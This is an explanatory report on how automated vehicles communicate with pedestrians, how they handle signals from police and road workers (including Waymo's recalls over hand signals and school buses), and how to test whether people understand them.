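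People can also learn new signals. *Road vehicles* (2025), a guidance document from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), includes a short history of vehicle lights. A 1909 patent proposed hand-shaped lights to show a driver's intended movements, because people already understood hand signals. Some early brake lights spelled out "STOP", and others turned green when the driver pressed the accelerator. Flashing indicators took until 1965 to become almost universal on new European cars. People had to learn what a flashing amber light means, so a pulsing cyan one could become just as familiar.

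People mostly judge vehicles by their movement and cope well without a visible driver, so external displays may be unnecessary. Nearly all the experiments compare a car that has a display with one that doesn't, while both brake identically, so they don't test whether earlier or firmer braking would have brought the same gain without new hardware. Toyota, whose safety research centre contributed to ISO's guidance, similarly says that using movement to communicate could reduce the need for unnecessary hardware.

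The measured benefits of displays are also mainly quicker decisions and a greater sense of safety, neither of which shows that displays reduce collisions. In real traffic, several vehicles may be flashing at once. Lee and Domeyer conclude that it remains unclear whether displays are needed, and that much of the research has used contrived scenes that leave out the side effects.

The opponents seem right about ordinary approaches, where a car that brakes early has already shown what it will do. The supporters have a better case for stopped and very slow agents, whose movement shows little or nothing. A team could reasonably make the agent's braking as clear as possible first, then add a plain light that comes on only when the agent is committed to yielding. The evidence doesn't support displaying "WALK" or projecting a green crossing. These signals may speed up a pedestrian's decision, but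 the agent can't guarantee that traffic in the other lane will stop.

### Guidance and practice

ISO has published two documents on external displays. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2018) recommends that if automated vehicles have displays, the whole industry should use the same signals. There should be few of them, and they should be easy to learn and to notice without being distracting. The 2025 document adds more detailed guidance on matters such as colour, brightness and position. Lee and Domeyer sum up the advice in the two documents as three rules:

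- A display should fit the vehicle's movement and never contradict it.
- It shouldn't advise other road users, because no vehicle can take every situation into account.
- It should have as few messages as possible, and no more than three.

Several of the tested designs would break at least one of these rules.

| Display | Messages | Advice to pedestrians? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyan strip with a moving segment | 2: active, yielding | No |
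| Liu and Hirayama's windscreen sign | 2: not moving, about to leave | No |
| Sun and colleagues' text | 2: "WALK", "DON'T WALK" | Yes |
| Tran and colleagues' separate displays | 3: driving itself, preparing to yield, green crossing | Yes, in effect |
| Tran and colleagues' linked displays | 5: the same three, a red crossing and a Wi-Fi symbol | Yes, in effect |

Neither document says whether vehicles need displays, and neither is law. The 2025 document describes itself as guidance to support future standards. It also assumes that people will recognise driverless vehicles by their distinctive look, in which case a light that only indicates that the car drives itself would add little information.

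The robotaxi company Waymo has used the displays on its cars' roof domes to show pedestrians that a car is yielding and to warn drivers behind that somebody is crossing. The warning is sensible because those drivers can't see the person crossing and may otherwise try to overtake the stopped car. Zoox, another robotaxi company, has built lights and outward-facing speakers into its vehicles.

ISO's 2025 guidance covers cars, lorries and buses, but not delivery or cleaning robots. Evidence on such robots is limited to small studies, such as Amazon's test of turn signals on a warehouse robot. The three rules should work well enough for these robots, but the meanings of the lights may not carry over. Someone who has learned on the road that a pulsing cyan light means "yielding" could reasonably think a cleaning robot is yielding when it pulses cyan because its battery is low.

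## Following hand signals from police and road workers

A driver can decline when a pedestrian waves the car on, but must obey when a police officer does the same. The officer's signal overrides the lights and signs, so a car may have to stop at a green light or drive through a red one. Software that recognises the gesture correctly can still respond wrongly if it treats the officer as an ordinary pedestrian.

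An officer would choose one outcome from the payoff table for the woman and the driver. If the officer tells her to cross and the driver to wait, each does best by obeying, provided the other obeys too. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. The officer's signals save people from negotiating, but people probably also check less for themselves. A driver whom an officer beckons into a junction assumes the officer is holding everybody else back, and may not be watching for a car that ignores the order.

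An agent therefore has to work out four things:

- Who is signalling. It may be an officer, a road worker, or a man in a yellow vest on his way home.
- What authority that person has. Local law decides whether drivers must obey road workers, firefighters, school crossing guards or event stewards, so a team needs a separate list for each place.
- Whom the signal is for. An officer may hold back one road with one hand while beckoning another road with the other, and drivers on all four roads can see both hands.
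- How long the order lasts. A pedestrian's wave is out of date within seconds. An order to stop lasts until someone ends it, even if the officer's arm comes down as soon as the car has stopped.

### The recall of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 robotaxis with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The cars might not stay stopped after first stopping for an officer's hand signal, and so might enter a junction without permission. These details come from 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report that summarises the regulator's notice. The recall appears to cover Waymo's entire driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

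Waymo's recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that a Waymo was following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer.

This may have been a crash in Austin in May 2026, which Waymo described in NHTSA's *Report 30270-14977* (2026). The Waymo stopped at a junction where police officers were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear, and drove in. One of the officers had just sent another car in from the side. The Waymo slowed to let it pass, but the two collided while the Waymo was travelling at 8 mph (13 km/h). Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing. The date and the stage at which the Waymo went wrong both fit the recall, but the crash report doesn't mention a hidden officer, so the match is only likely.

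Reports differ on when Waymo fixed the software. The regulator's notice covers versions older than the release of 17 September 2026, which implies that this release contained the fix. Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed the update on 6 November. Both could be right if the September release took seven weeks to reach every car. That would be slow, since Waymo rolled out an urgent fix to its whole fleet in only 12 days a year earlier. The November date might instead belong to a second recall, about closed freeway lanes, that Waymo filed on the same day. In either case, the cars had the hand-signal fix before Waymo filed the recall.

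### Forgetting an order

The most likely fault is that the software did not retain the officer's order. If software decides what to do only from what the cameras show at each moment, it loses the order when a bus passes in front of the officer, and the car returns to its ordinary rules. Under those rules, it goes through a junction once the way is clear, which is what the car in Austin did. This explanation is inferred from the sequence of events. The car might instead have misread a wave to another driver as permission to go, or retained the order but given something else priority over it.

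To avoid forgetting an officer's order, an agent should store it separately from what it currently sees. The record should include who gave the order, what it was, whom it was for, and what would end it. If the agent loses sight of the officer, it should become less sure what the officer is doing now but keep the record.

A short timer wouldn't be enough for the agent to assume that an order to stop had lapsed. Suppose officers hold each road back for 40 seconds on average and are equally likely to release it at any moment. If a bus hides the officer for five seconds, the chance that the officer has released the car in that time is only 12%. If moving against a standing order counts as a conflict, and the agent keeps to the 1% threshold used earlier for driving on, the officer would have to stay hidden for about three minutes before the agent could assume the order had lapsed.

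An order that never lapses is a problem too, because officers sometimes finish and drive away without releasing anyone. An agent could reasonably treat an order to stop as over in any of three situations:

- The same officer, or a colleague who has taken over, waves it on.
- The officer has visibly left the road, the lights or signs are working, and other traffic on the agent's road is moving normally.
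- A remote operator has confirmed with the police that the road is open.

An officer's signal to stop still applies when the light turns green or a gap opens in the cross traffic. The officer may have made that gap for someone else.

### Stopping for a school bus, then leaving

Waymo's cars had already had trouble staying stopped. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and folds in the arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo in Atlanta that came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus on 22 September 2025 and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm.

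NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed that December to recall 3,067 vehicles, traces this to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users meant to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and move off to make way. Memory doesn't explain this, since the bus and its lights were there all along.

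The feature was old and had not caused trouble like this before. A change to the prediction software triggered the problem, so developers have good reason to retest after every release whether an agent stays stopped, even if the release seems unrelated to stopping.

Sources differ on how many buses the cars passed. Waymo's filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The Robot Report describes a letter in which Austin's school district alone counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, one of them moments after a student crossed in front of the car.

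Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated every car so that it no longer prioritized getting out of the way over waiting for the school bus. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that a year later the regulator, NHTSA, opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, and that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that a query isn't a finding, and reports Waymo's statement that its cars have had no citations since March.

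The fact that most of the incidents came after the update is only weak evidence against it, because the period after the update was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete. Nearly a year passed between then and the query, including about nine months of school. If the cars drove equally far in each school month, the monthly rate could have fallen by three-quarters and most of the incidents would still have come afterwards. So the update may have helped a lot, but it clearly didn't stop the cars from passing buses. Some of the later cases may have had other causes. In one of the Austin cases, a remote assistant wrongly told a taxi that the bus wasn't signalling.

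### The traffic break on I-280

On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was using a manoeuvre called a traffic break to hold back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco so that debris could be cleared. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Hogan found this confusing at first, but slowed down and stayed behind the police.

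In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a passenger's video of a Waymo trying to get around stopped traffic. The car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. One patrol car swerved into the gap, and the Waymo eventually returned to the queue. The Highway Patrol said it hadn't been in touch with Waymo before or after the incident, so nobody had told the company's remote staff what the police were doing.

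California soon barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, mainly because they kept driving into construction zones, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide.

| Case | What told the car to stay | Why it moved | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-signal recall | An officer's hand | Probably lost the order when the officer was out of sight | One |
| School-bus recall | Flashing lights and a stop arm | Put clearing the way for priority vehicles ahead of waiting | None in Waymo's filing |
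| Traffic break | Patrol cars across the lanes | Unknown, but perhaps didn't recognise an order at all | None |

In all three cases, the car moved, or tried to, before anyone had cleared it to go. I wouldn't treat them as one bug, because they probably need different repairs. The first would need a memory, the second a change in priorities, and the third a way to recognise the order.

The cars may also share a deeper problem, because driving software mostly deals with obstacles. A car can disregard an obstacle once there is room to go round it, but it must obey an officer's order even when the road beside the officer is empty. Waymo's July 2026 recall over construction zones fits this pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the cars' behaviour partly to failing to recognise the zones and partly to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

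All of these incidents involve Waymo, which has a very large driverless fleet and has to report its crashes. Other companies' cars may do no better. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That can be true even if the cars respond badly to police officers directing traffic, because they rarely encounter one.

### Stopping needs less proof than going

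An agent can rarely be certain that someone has authority, but how certain it needs to be depends on what that person orders it to do. Here q is the chance that a signal is genuine and meant for the agent, and the penalties are still 5 for a needless wait and 500 for a conflict.

If a signal means "stop", ignoring a genuine one may cause a traffic conflict, while obeying a false one only wastes time. The agent should therefore obey when q, the probability that the signal is genuine, is above about 1%. If the signal means "go through the red light", the consequences are reversed, so q has to be above about 99%. Creeping forward would lower that threshold to about 91%.

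An agent should stop for almost anyone who seems to be telling it to stop, but it should break a traffic rule only when someone tells it to and almost certainly has the authority to give that instruction.

Stopping isn't always safe, though. In Waymo's account of a January 2026 crash in Los Angeles, published in NHTSA's *Report 30270-13664* (2026), a car was approaching a green light when it slowed for a police officer standing partly in the road. It began to change lanes as it slowed, the light turned yellow, and it stopped partly in each lane. An SUV behind it steered left to pass and hit its rear corner. The report doesn't describe the officer's signal, so slowing may have been correct. But drivers behind an agent don't expect it to stop at a green light, so when it stops for an officer there, it should brake early and gently and stay in its lane.

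### A bystander after a crash

After a crash, somebody often starts directing traffic before the police arrive. This person usually has no legal authority but may know something the agent can't detect, for example that someone is lying behind the wrecked van.

The agent should treat "stop" from a bystander as binding and look for evidence of a crash, such as debris, damaged cars, or other drivers obeying the same person. It should treat "go" as useful information about the road ahead. If the bystander waves it round the wreck, it can follow at walking pace, but only where its own sensors show that the path is clear. If it can't see far enough down the oncoming lane, it should wait and ask a remote operator. It should never pass a red light because a bystander tells it to. Once an officer arrives, it should follow the officer's signals instead of the bystander's.

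An agent that wrongly ignores a bystander's signal could drive over an injured person. Wrongly obeying a "stop" delays it by a few minutes, but wrongly obeying a "go" could put it in front of a lorry that the bystander hadn't noticed.

### A wave through a red light

When an officer waves traffic through a red light, the agent has to be 99% sure the wave is meant for it before it proceeds. Seeing a uniform isn't enough, because the officer may be waving to the next lane. The agent should also check whether the officer is facing it, whether the cross traffic has stopped, and whether other cars on its own road have started to move.

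If the agent still isn't sure, it can wait for the officer to repeat the signal, as officers normally do when they want a car to move. It can also creep forward half a metre, provided it stays behind the stop line. The officer will probably keep waving if the signal was meant for the agent, and put up a palm if it wasn't. When the agent does go, it should go slowly and be ready to brake, since a driver can have an officer's permission and still be hit, as the other driver in the Austin crash was.

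An agent that wrongly waits blocks the junction, and the officer may have to leave the middle of it to deal with the car. If an ambulance is in the queue, the delay could be fatal. If the agent wrongly goes, it enters the path of drivers who have a green light or an officer's permission and don't expect it.

### Two people who disagree

Suppose a road worker at one end of a single open lane holds up a stop sign, while an officer farther along beckons. The signals may not conflict, because the officer could be beckoning a car already in the lane. The agent should first check whether each signal is meant for it.

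If two people directing traffic give the agent opposite signals, it should stop. Opposite signals from equally reliable people cancel out, even if each person is right 95% of the time, so the agent knows no more than it did before they signalled. Stopping also gives them a chance to notice each other. The agent can go once both agree, or once the person with more authority has plainly seen the other's signal and repeats the order to go. A police officer would normally outrank a road worker, but the worker may be the only one who can see a digger reversing into the lane, so rank alone shouldn't decide whether the agent goes.

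Waiting unnecessarily makes the queue longer and annoys some drivers, but a vehicle that goes when it should wait could meet an oncoming car in a lane with no room to pass, or hit a worker who thought the lane was closed.

### A prankster in a yellow vest

Hogan asks what happens if the person directing traffic isn't a police officer and waves the car through a red light. The 99% standard is the main protection, because anyone can easily buy a yellow vest. The agent should also look for other evidence, such as a patrol car, a row of cones, or a notice of roadworks. It should apply the same standard to an order to leave its route, since someone could wave the car into an alley to rob a passenger.

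False orders to stop are harder to handle, because an agent that stops for almost anyone is easy to trap. It should still stop at first. If nothing supports the order after about half a minute, it should ask a remote operator, who can talk to the passenger and call the police. If the operator also finds no reason for the order, the agent can treat the person as an ordinary pedestrian and leave when its path is clear, preferably by turning round in case there is a hazard ahead. It must never push past someone standing in its way.

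If a robotaxi obeys a prankster's "stop", the passenger loses time and may be frightened or in danger. If it ignores a real order because the officer is in plain clothes, it could drive into whatever the officer is guarding. Human drivers differ in what fools them, but a trick that works on one robotaxi will probably work on every car running the same software, so the company needs to hear about the first case quickly.

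## Testing whether people and the agent understand each other

The driverless car that stopped for a family, then set off just as they began to cross, didn't hit anyone, because the family jumped back in time. If a team measured only collisions, that encounter would count as a success. A collision happens only when somebody misunderstands and nobody corrects for it, and people are good at correcting. Suppose, for illustration, that one encounter in 100 includes a misunderstanding, and quick reactions prevent a collision in all but one in 10,000 of those. In a million encounters, the team would record one collision and miss the other 9,999 misunderstandings.

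Near-collisions are more common, but counting them can also miss problems. De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues (2022), in *Interact or counteract?*, filmed two automated shuttles at five places on the Oslo waterfront, from an ordinary junction to a square full of pedestrians. The shuttles were so slow and cautious that near-collisions were too rare to analyse. Yet the shuttles failed to give way to people on pedestrian crossings in 26% of 78 encounters at one site and 50% of 32 at another. When turning right, they cut in front of cyclists going straight on in 23 of 61 encounters.

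In the areas the shuttles shared with pedestrians, people who met one head-on moved aside more than 90% of the time. This doesn't necessarily show that they understood the shuttles, which couldn't steer around anyone. De Ceunynck and colleagues suspect that most of the people who stayed put didn't know about this limitation.

### What to measure

A team can catch most misunderstandings with six measures taken from video, the agent's log and a short interview.

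| Measure | How to record it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed and false readings of each signal | Compare the agent's log with what people nearby meant, judged from video and interviews | Giving one accuracy figure for common and rare signals together |
| Time until someone moves | Time from the agent's first visible change of speed to the person's first step | Assuming that sooner is always better |
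| Stand-offs | Count the times both sides wait although either could go | Leaving out people who gave up and walked round |
| Reversed decisions | Count starts that end in a stop or a step back, on either side | Counting only the agent's |
| Near-conflicts | Time between one party leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it | Expecting this to show confusion at walking pace |
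| People's predictions | Ask what the agent was about to do, then compare the answer with its plan | Asking whether they understood it |

Tests of how well people read the agent should also measure both kinds of error. Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding cyclists’ perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews*, describe a study by Hensch and colleagues in which 79% of people correctly said that a car had no driver, but only 52% recognised when there was one, presumably because of glare on the windscreen. Testing only the seemingly empty car would have made people look much better at the task than they were.

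The same measures are easier to interpret if the team also takes them for encounters between people. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, did this in a driving simulator, using merges between two human drivers as the baseline for merges with an automated car. They measured drivers' sense of safety, their ratings of the other car's behaviour, their effort, and whether the merge succeeded. Effort is easy to overlook, since the other measures may look fine even when an agent never gets stuck only because everyone around it is working hard to avoid it.

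### Telling people changes the result

Berge and colleagues had 37 cyclists ride past a slow car on a Dutch campus four times. On two of those rides, a costume disguised the driver as an empty seat. In interviews afterwards, 11 cyclists (30%) mentioned that the driver had been missing. Another 19 talked about a driver without mentioning that the driver had been missing, and seven never mentioned a driver.

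The researchers then told the cyclists that the car could drive itself, and asked them to call out whether it had a driver as soon as they could tell. The cyclists were right in 127 of 136 trials, or 93%. Lee and Domeyer give this figure as 98%, which doesn't match the paper's counts.

The question also changed how people rode. They spent 45% of the last ten seconds before passing looking at the car, up from 27%, and slowed slightly more. So the 93% shows what cyclists can see when they try, and the 30% is closer to what they notice on an ordinary ride. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is a share of people and the other a share of answers, and someone can notice an empty seat without mentioning it.

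According to Lee and Domeyer, studies that told people about automated vehicles beforehand tended to find that people treated them differently, while studies that didn't often found no difference. *Predictors of cyclists' and pedestrians' behavior in interactions with turning (Automated) vehicles* (2025), a field study in Munich by Harkin and colleagues, is an exception. People started to cross sooner in front of a turning car with a hidden driver than in front of an ordinary one, and looked at it more often, though only 18.7% identified it as automated when asked afterwards.

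It is odd that people would behave differently towards something most of them hadn't identified. Perhaps many noticed something strange but didn't think of automation. Or the few who identified it might account for the whole difference. If the average person had set off 0.2 seconds sooner, for example, those few would have had to set off about a second sooner. A team can check this by comparing the behaviour of people who identified the automation with that of people who didn't.

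It would be sensible to test people before explaining the agent to them, since they can't unlearn the explanation for a later test. The results for uninformed people matter most for a station or a city street, where few people will have received an explanation.

### One experiment in four settings

Results can differ widely between test settings, as Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler (2020) found by running the same experiment four times for *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle’s Driving Behavior on Pedestrians*. People in Germany stood, or imagined standing, at the edge of a shared space as a car approached at 28.5 km/h. They pressed a button when they thought they knew what the car would do, then said whether it would go first or let them cross. The table gives the share of correct answers.

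| What the car did | Real car, hidden driver | Virtual reality | Video of the real car | Video of the virtual car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielded, braking gently from 40 m away | 100% | 97% | 89% | 96% |
| Yielded, braking hard from 15 m away | 23% | 70% | 39% | 36% |
| Went first at a steady speed | 97% | 97% | 93% | 98% |
| Went first after slowing to 13 km/h | 29% | 60% | 68% | 72% |

Early braking was clearer than late braking in every setting, so a team could have used any of them to choose between the two. But a team that tested late braking only in virtual reality would have thought that most people understood it, even though more than three-quarters of answers about the real car were wrong.

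Some of that gap may come from when people answered. In virtual reality, 21 people correctly recognised the late yield and had usable timing data, and 9 of them waited until the car stopped before answering. Nobody did that with the real car. The people who saw the real car were also older on average (41, compared with 27), and the virtual car made no sound. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gap came from the headset.

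The most worrying answers came from people who thought a car was yielding when it wasn't, and said they would cross. When the car slowed down and then went first, 23% of answers were of this kind with the real car and 16% in virtual reality. A team should report this figure separately, since the opposite mistake usually only causes a delay.

Other results are more consistent across study methods. Şahin Ippoliti (2023) used a hidden driver to study who goes first at a narrow point in the road, and found that the car's acceleration and braking affected drivers' choices, in line with earlier simulator studies. Harkin's *Interaction at Intersections* combined the Munich study with two video experiments. Early, continuous braking went with more confident behaviour throughout, but making a car seem driverless had inconsistent effects on video. Findings about movement may therefore transfer more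 reliably than findings about whether a car seems driverless.

### What each setting can show

| Setting | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Images and video | Which of many designs confuse people, at low cost (images can't show movement) | What people would do with their bodies, or how the agent would respond |
| Virtual reality | Reactions to dangerous encounters, recorded in detail | How people act when they could really get hurt |
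| Linked simulators | How two people adjust to each other, move by move | What unprepared passers-by do |
| Wizard-of-Oz studies | How people react to a real machine that seems to drive itself | The mistakes of the actual software |
| Filmed deployments | What the actual agent and the public do to each other | What caused the result, or how often rare events go wrong |

Cheap tests can reveal when people misread an agent's signals. U.S. DOT's *Configure Automated Shuttle Speed and Signaling Systems to Improve Shuttle interactions* (2025) describes slow shuttles in Rochester, Minnesota, that used hazard lights when yielding to pedestrians. A crowdsourced study and a driving-simulator study both suggested that the lights confused other drivers, who might then overtake. A team that questioned only pedestrians would have missed this.

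Virtual reality setups differ in which body movements they record. In *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026), participants crossed a virtual road by using a hand controller to start, pause and resume walking. The system recorded their position throughout, but a controller can't register a shift of weight or a foot going back to the kerb, so studying hesitation requires a setup in which people use their bodies. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Human–Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles*, the collection that includes the four-setting experiment, describes two: a motion-tracking suit worn with a headset, and hidden pressure sensors that record when someone steps off a pavement in front of a video.

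Tests run entirely in simulation are even weaker. Scarì and colleagues point out that simulated people who replay recorded paths don't react to the agent, and those who do react follow simple models known to misrepresent drivers.

Wizard-of-Oz studies don't always convince participants that the vehicle is automated. Berge and colleagues list earlier studies in which between 40% and 100% of participants believed it was. Their belief may not always matter. *Only Trust a Hidden Wizard* (2024) found similar trust and crossing behaviour whether people saw only the vehicle or could also see the person steering it by remote control and had to imagine it was automated. But the paper advises caution when the experiment includes simulated errors, which a team testing misunderstandings most needs to include.

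Field studies capture reactions that video and virtual reality can't fully reproduce, but *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026) warns that a fault in the final run can ruin much of the data. It suggests rehearsing with vision-language models as simulated participants. This could expose gaps in the study plan, but a model's answer isn't evidence that a person would understand the agent.

Comparing what people say with what they do also helps. In *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing*, Hulse paired a survey about imagined encounters with observations of people around real shuttle pods in a shared space in London.

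### How many encounters are enough?

When a car's light falsely signalled that the car was yielding, 3 of 31 people crossed unsafely. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 2% to 26%. If the true rate were below that range, three or more unsafe crossings would happen less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above, three or fewer would happen less than 2.5% of the time.

If the true rate were 2%, the chance of three or more unsafe crossings among 31 people would be about 2.4%, so 2% is roughly the lower limit. If the true rate were 26%, the chance of three or fewer would be about 2.3%, so 26% is roughly the upper limit.

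Observing no unsafe crossings also leaves the true rate uncertain. Even if the true rate were 9%, a test with 31 people would still have no unsafe crossings about one time in 20.

The same reasoning gives the length of a trial meant to show that failures are rare. If an agent fails in a share p of encounters, the chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, a team needs that chance to be at most 5% when p is 0.001:

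0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A quick rule is to divide three by the failure rate. One failure during the trial raises the requirement to about 4,740 encounters.

An agent has to fail much less often than the limit allows to be likely to pass. One that fails on average once in 2,000 encounters has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure. Even at one failure in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

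The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent and resemble the ones the agent will have later. Three thousand encounters with the same 50 commuters provide far less evidence than encounters with 3,000 different people. If 1% of those people are wheelchair users, the trial includes only 30 of them, and 30 encounters without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10% for that group.

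### The 2026 deployment checklist

*A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) gives practical advice drawn from the team's own deployments and from interviews with six other researchers. It groups 48 topics by stage (before, during or after the deployment) and by whether they concern the robot, the people in the study or the public place.

Simple advice includes visiting the site at the time of day when the robot will run, testing the robot there, keeping emergency exits clear, and giving the public a way to contact the researchers. Researchers should also write down unexpected behaviour as it happens. At a university rotunda, the robot's handlers noted that people stood around inside on a rainy day instead of walking through. Without that note, someone analysing the data later could easily have thought that the robot had made them stop.

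Liang and colleagues hadn't yet consulted an expert from the global south, so the checklist may miss what is normal or rude in many places. It helps a team organise a deployment, but the team still has to decide how well the robot must perform.

### A short acceptance test

A team could use the following test before letting an agent run without staff beside it. The numbers are suggestions.

1. **Film the place without the agent.** Take the same measures for encounters between people, at busy and quiet times.
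2. **Run the agent among people who know nothing about it.** Keep staff close enough to stop it. Straight after an encounter, ask people what they thought it was about to do, before explaining anything.
3. **Stage the rare signals.** Include a refused offer, a wave meant for someone else, and an order to stop from an officer who then disappears behind a bus. Sixty varied runs of each without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails less than 5% of the time in such runs.
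4. **Test groups.** Use pairs, families and queues, and have one person hold another back. Lee and Domeyer describe a virtual-reality study by Hübner and colleagues in which people crossed earlier and more confidently when others were crossing, so results for people on their own may not apply.
5. **Test with disabled people and children.** Pay wheelchair users, blind people with canes, deaf people and people with walking frames to take part, and report each group separately. Children can say what they think the agent will do from behind a barrier, with a parent's consent. Use child-sized dummies to test the braking.
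6. **Record 3,000 ordinary encounters.** Repeat the staged runs after every software release, and start this count again if the release changes how the agent predicts or responds to people.

The agent should fail the test outright if it moves while an order to stop is still in force, or if it signals that it is yielding and then drives at someone who accepts the offer to go first. In both cases, the agent breaks a promise that people may already be relying on.

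The other pass marks are harder to set. Lee and Domeyer say the field still needs clear criteria and thresholds. Nobody has justified a figure for how many people must predict the agent correctly, how long a stand-off may last, or how much worse the results may be for one group than another. The limit of 1 in 1,000 is equally arbitrary. Failures also differ in severity, and one that makes someone wait matters far less than one that makes them jump. Time gaps that count as near-conflicts on roads may mean little in a corridor, where people pass close to each other all day.

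Matching human behaviour can be too low a standard. In Oslo, ordinary drivers failed to give way in 31% and 50% of encounters at the same two sites, so the shuttles were not measurably worse. De Ceunynck and colleagues argue that automated shuttles should break traffic rules rarely if ever. A local human baseline seems reasonable for judging hesitation and stand-offs, but not for excusing a failure to yield to someone on a crossing. A team should publish its pass marks before the trial, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose ones that its agent has met.

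## How agents can change local customs

A team that judges its agent against local human behaviour assumes that this behaviour will stay the same once the agent arrives. It may not, because people who meet agents every day could start to treat them, and one another, differently. This worry combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- People take advantage of agents that always yield.
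- People stop doing one another small favours, such as taking turns.
- People take on the work of making room for agents.
- Local customs drift towards what machines can handle.

### Stepping out in front of a car that always stops

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) uses game theory to argue that pedestrians will take advantage of driverless cars. The post summarises a journal article printed in 2018. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. An encounter between a pedestrian and a car at a crossing is similar, and the payoff table for the woman and the driver shows one version of it.

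With the payoffs in that table, the woman should step out only if the chance that the driver keeps going is below about 2%. If a collision counts as a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, which is more realistic, the limit is about 0.02%. Millard-Ball says pedestrians now yield even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or not looking. A self-driving car that is never impaired or distracted and always obeys the law would bring the risk below the limit, as long as it had room to brake.

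Millard-Ball imagines city centres in 2050 where people cross wherever they like, children play basketball in residential streets, and self-driving cars barely move. The cars might also cut in front of one another, since each could count on the other to brake. According to a news article from UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, slow journeys in cities may hold back adoption of the cars.

None of this has happened yet, and the argument depends on people knowing which cars drive themselves. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that pedestrians may be unable to tell self-driving cars from others while both share the road. Suppose human drivers fail to stop 5% of the time, agents always stop, and a collision has a utility of -100 for the pedestrian. If she can't tell the cars apart, agents would have to make up more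 than 61% of traffic before stepping out was worth the risk. But many of today's robotaxis have large sensors on their roofs, so people can recognise them long before they are that common.

The argument also holds only if agents always yield. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation into hundreds of incidents, including some in which Waymo's robotaxis allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians. San Francisco residents reported close calls involving schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Even so, a pedestrian who has heard about the incidents has good reason to wait.

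### Exploiting a cooperative machine

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played economic games with either another person or an AI. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person but exploited it more, according to *Ophelia Deroy*, a NOMIS Foundation summary of the work. People who could take advantage of an agent might still choose not to. But Deroy, the study's senior author, warns in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that if nobody lets driverless cars join the traffic, they will cause jams at the side of the road.

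*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of 604 people in the earlier American study. In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game at once, with 30 points for each player, or trust the second player. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time, and each earns more by being selfish whatever the other does. The researchers paid participants for their points.

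| Who cooperated | US, with a person | US, with AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second player in the Trust game | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Player in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The second player in the Trust game is a bit like a driver who has just been let into a queue, because the other player has already taken the risk. Americans returned the favour to a person more than twice as often as to the AI. They also felt less guilty about exploiting the AI, rating their guilt at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.5 after exploiting a person. Japanese participants who exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average.

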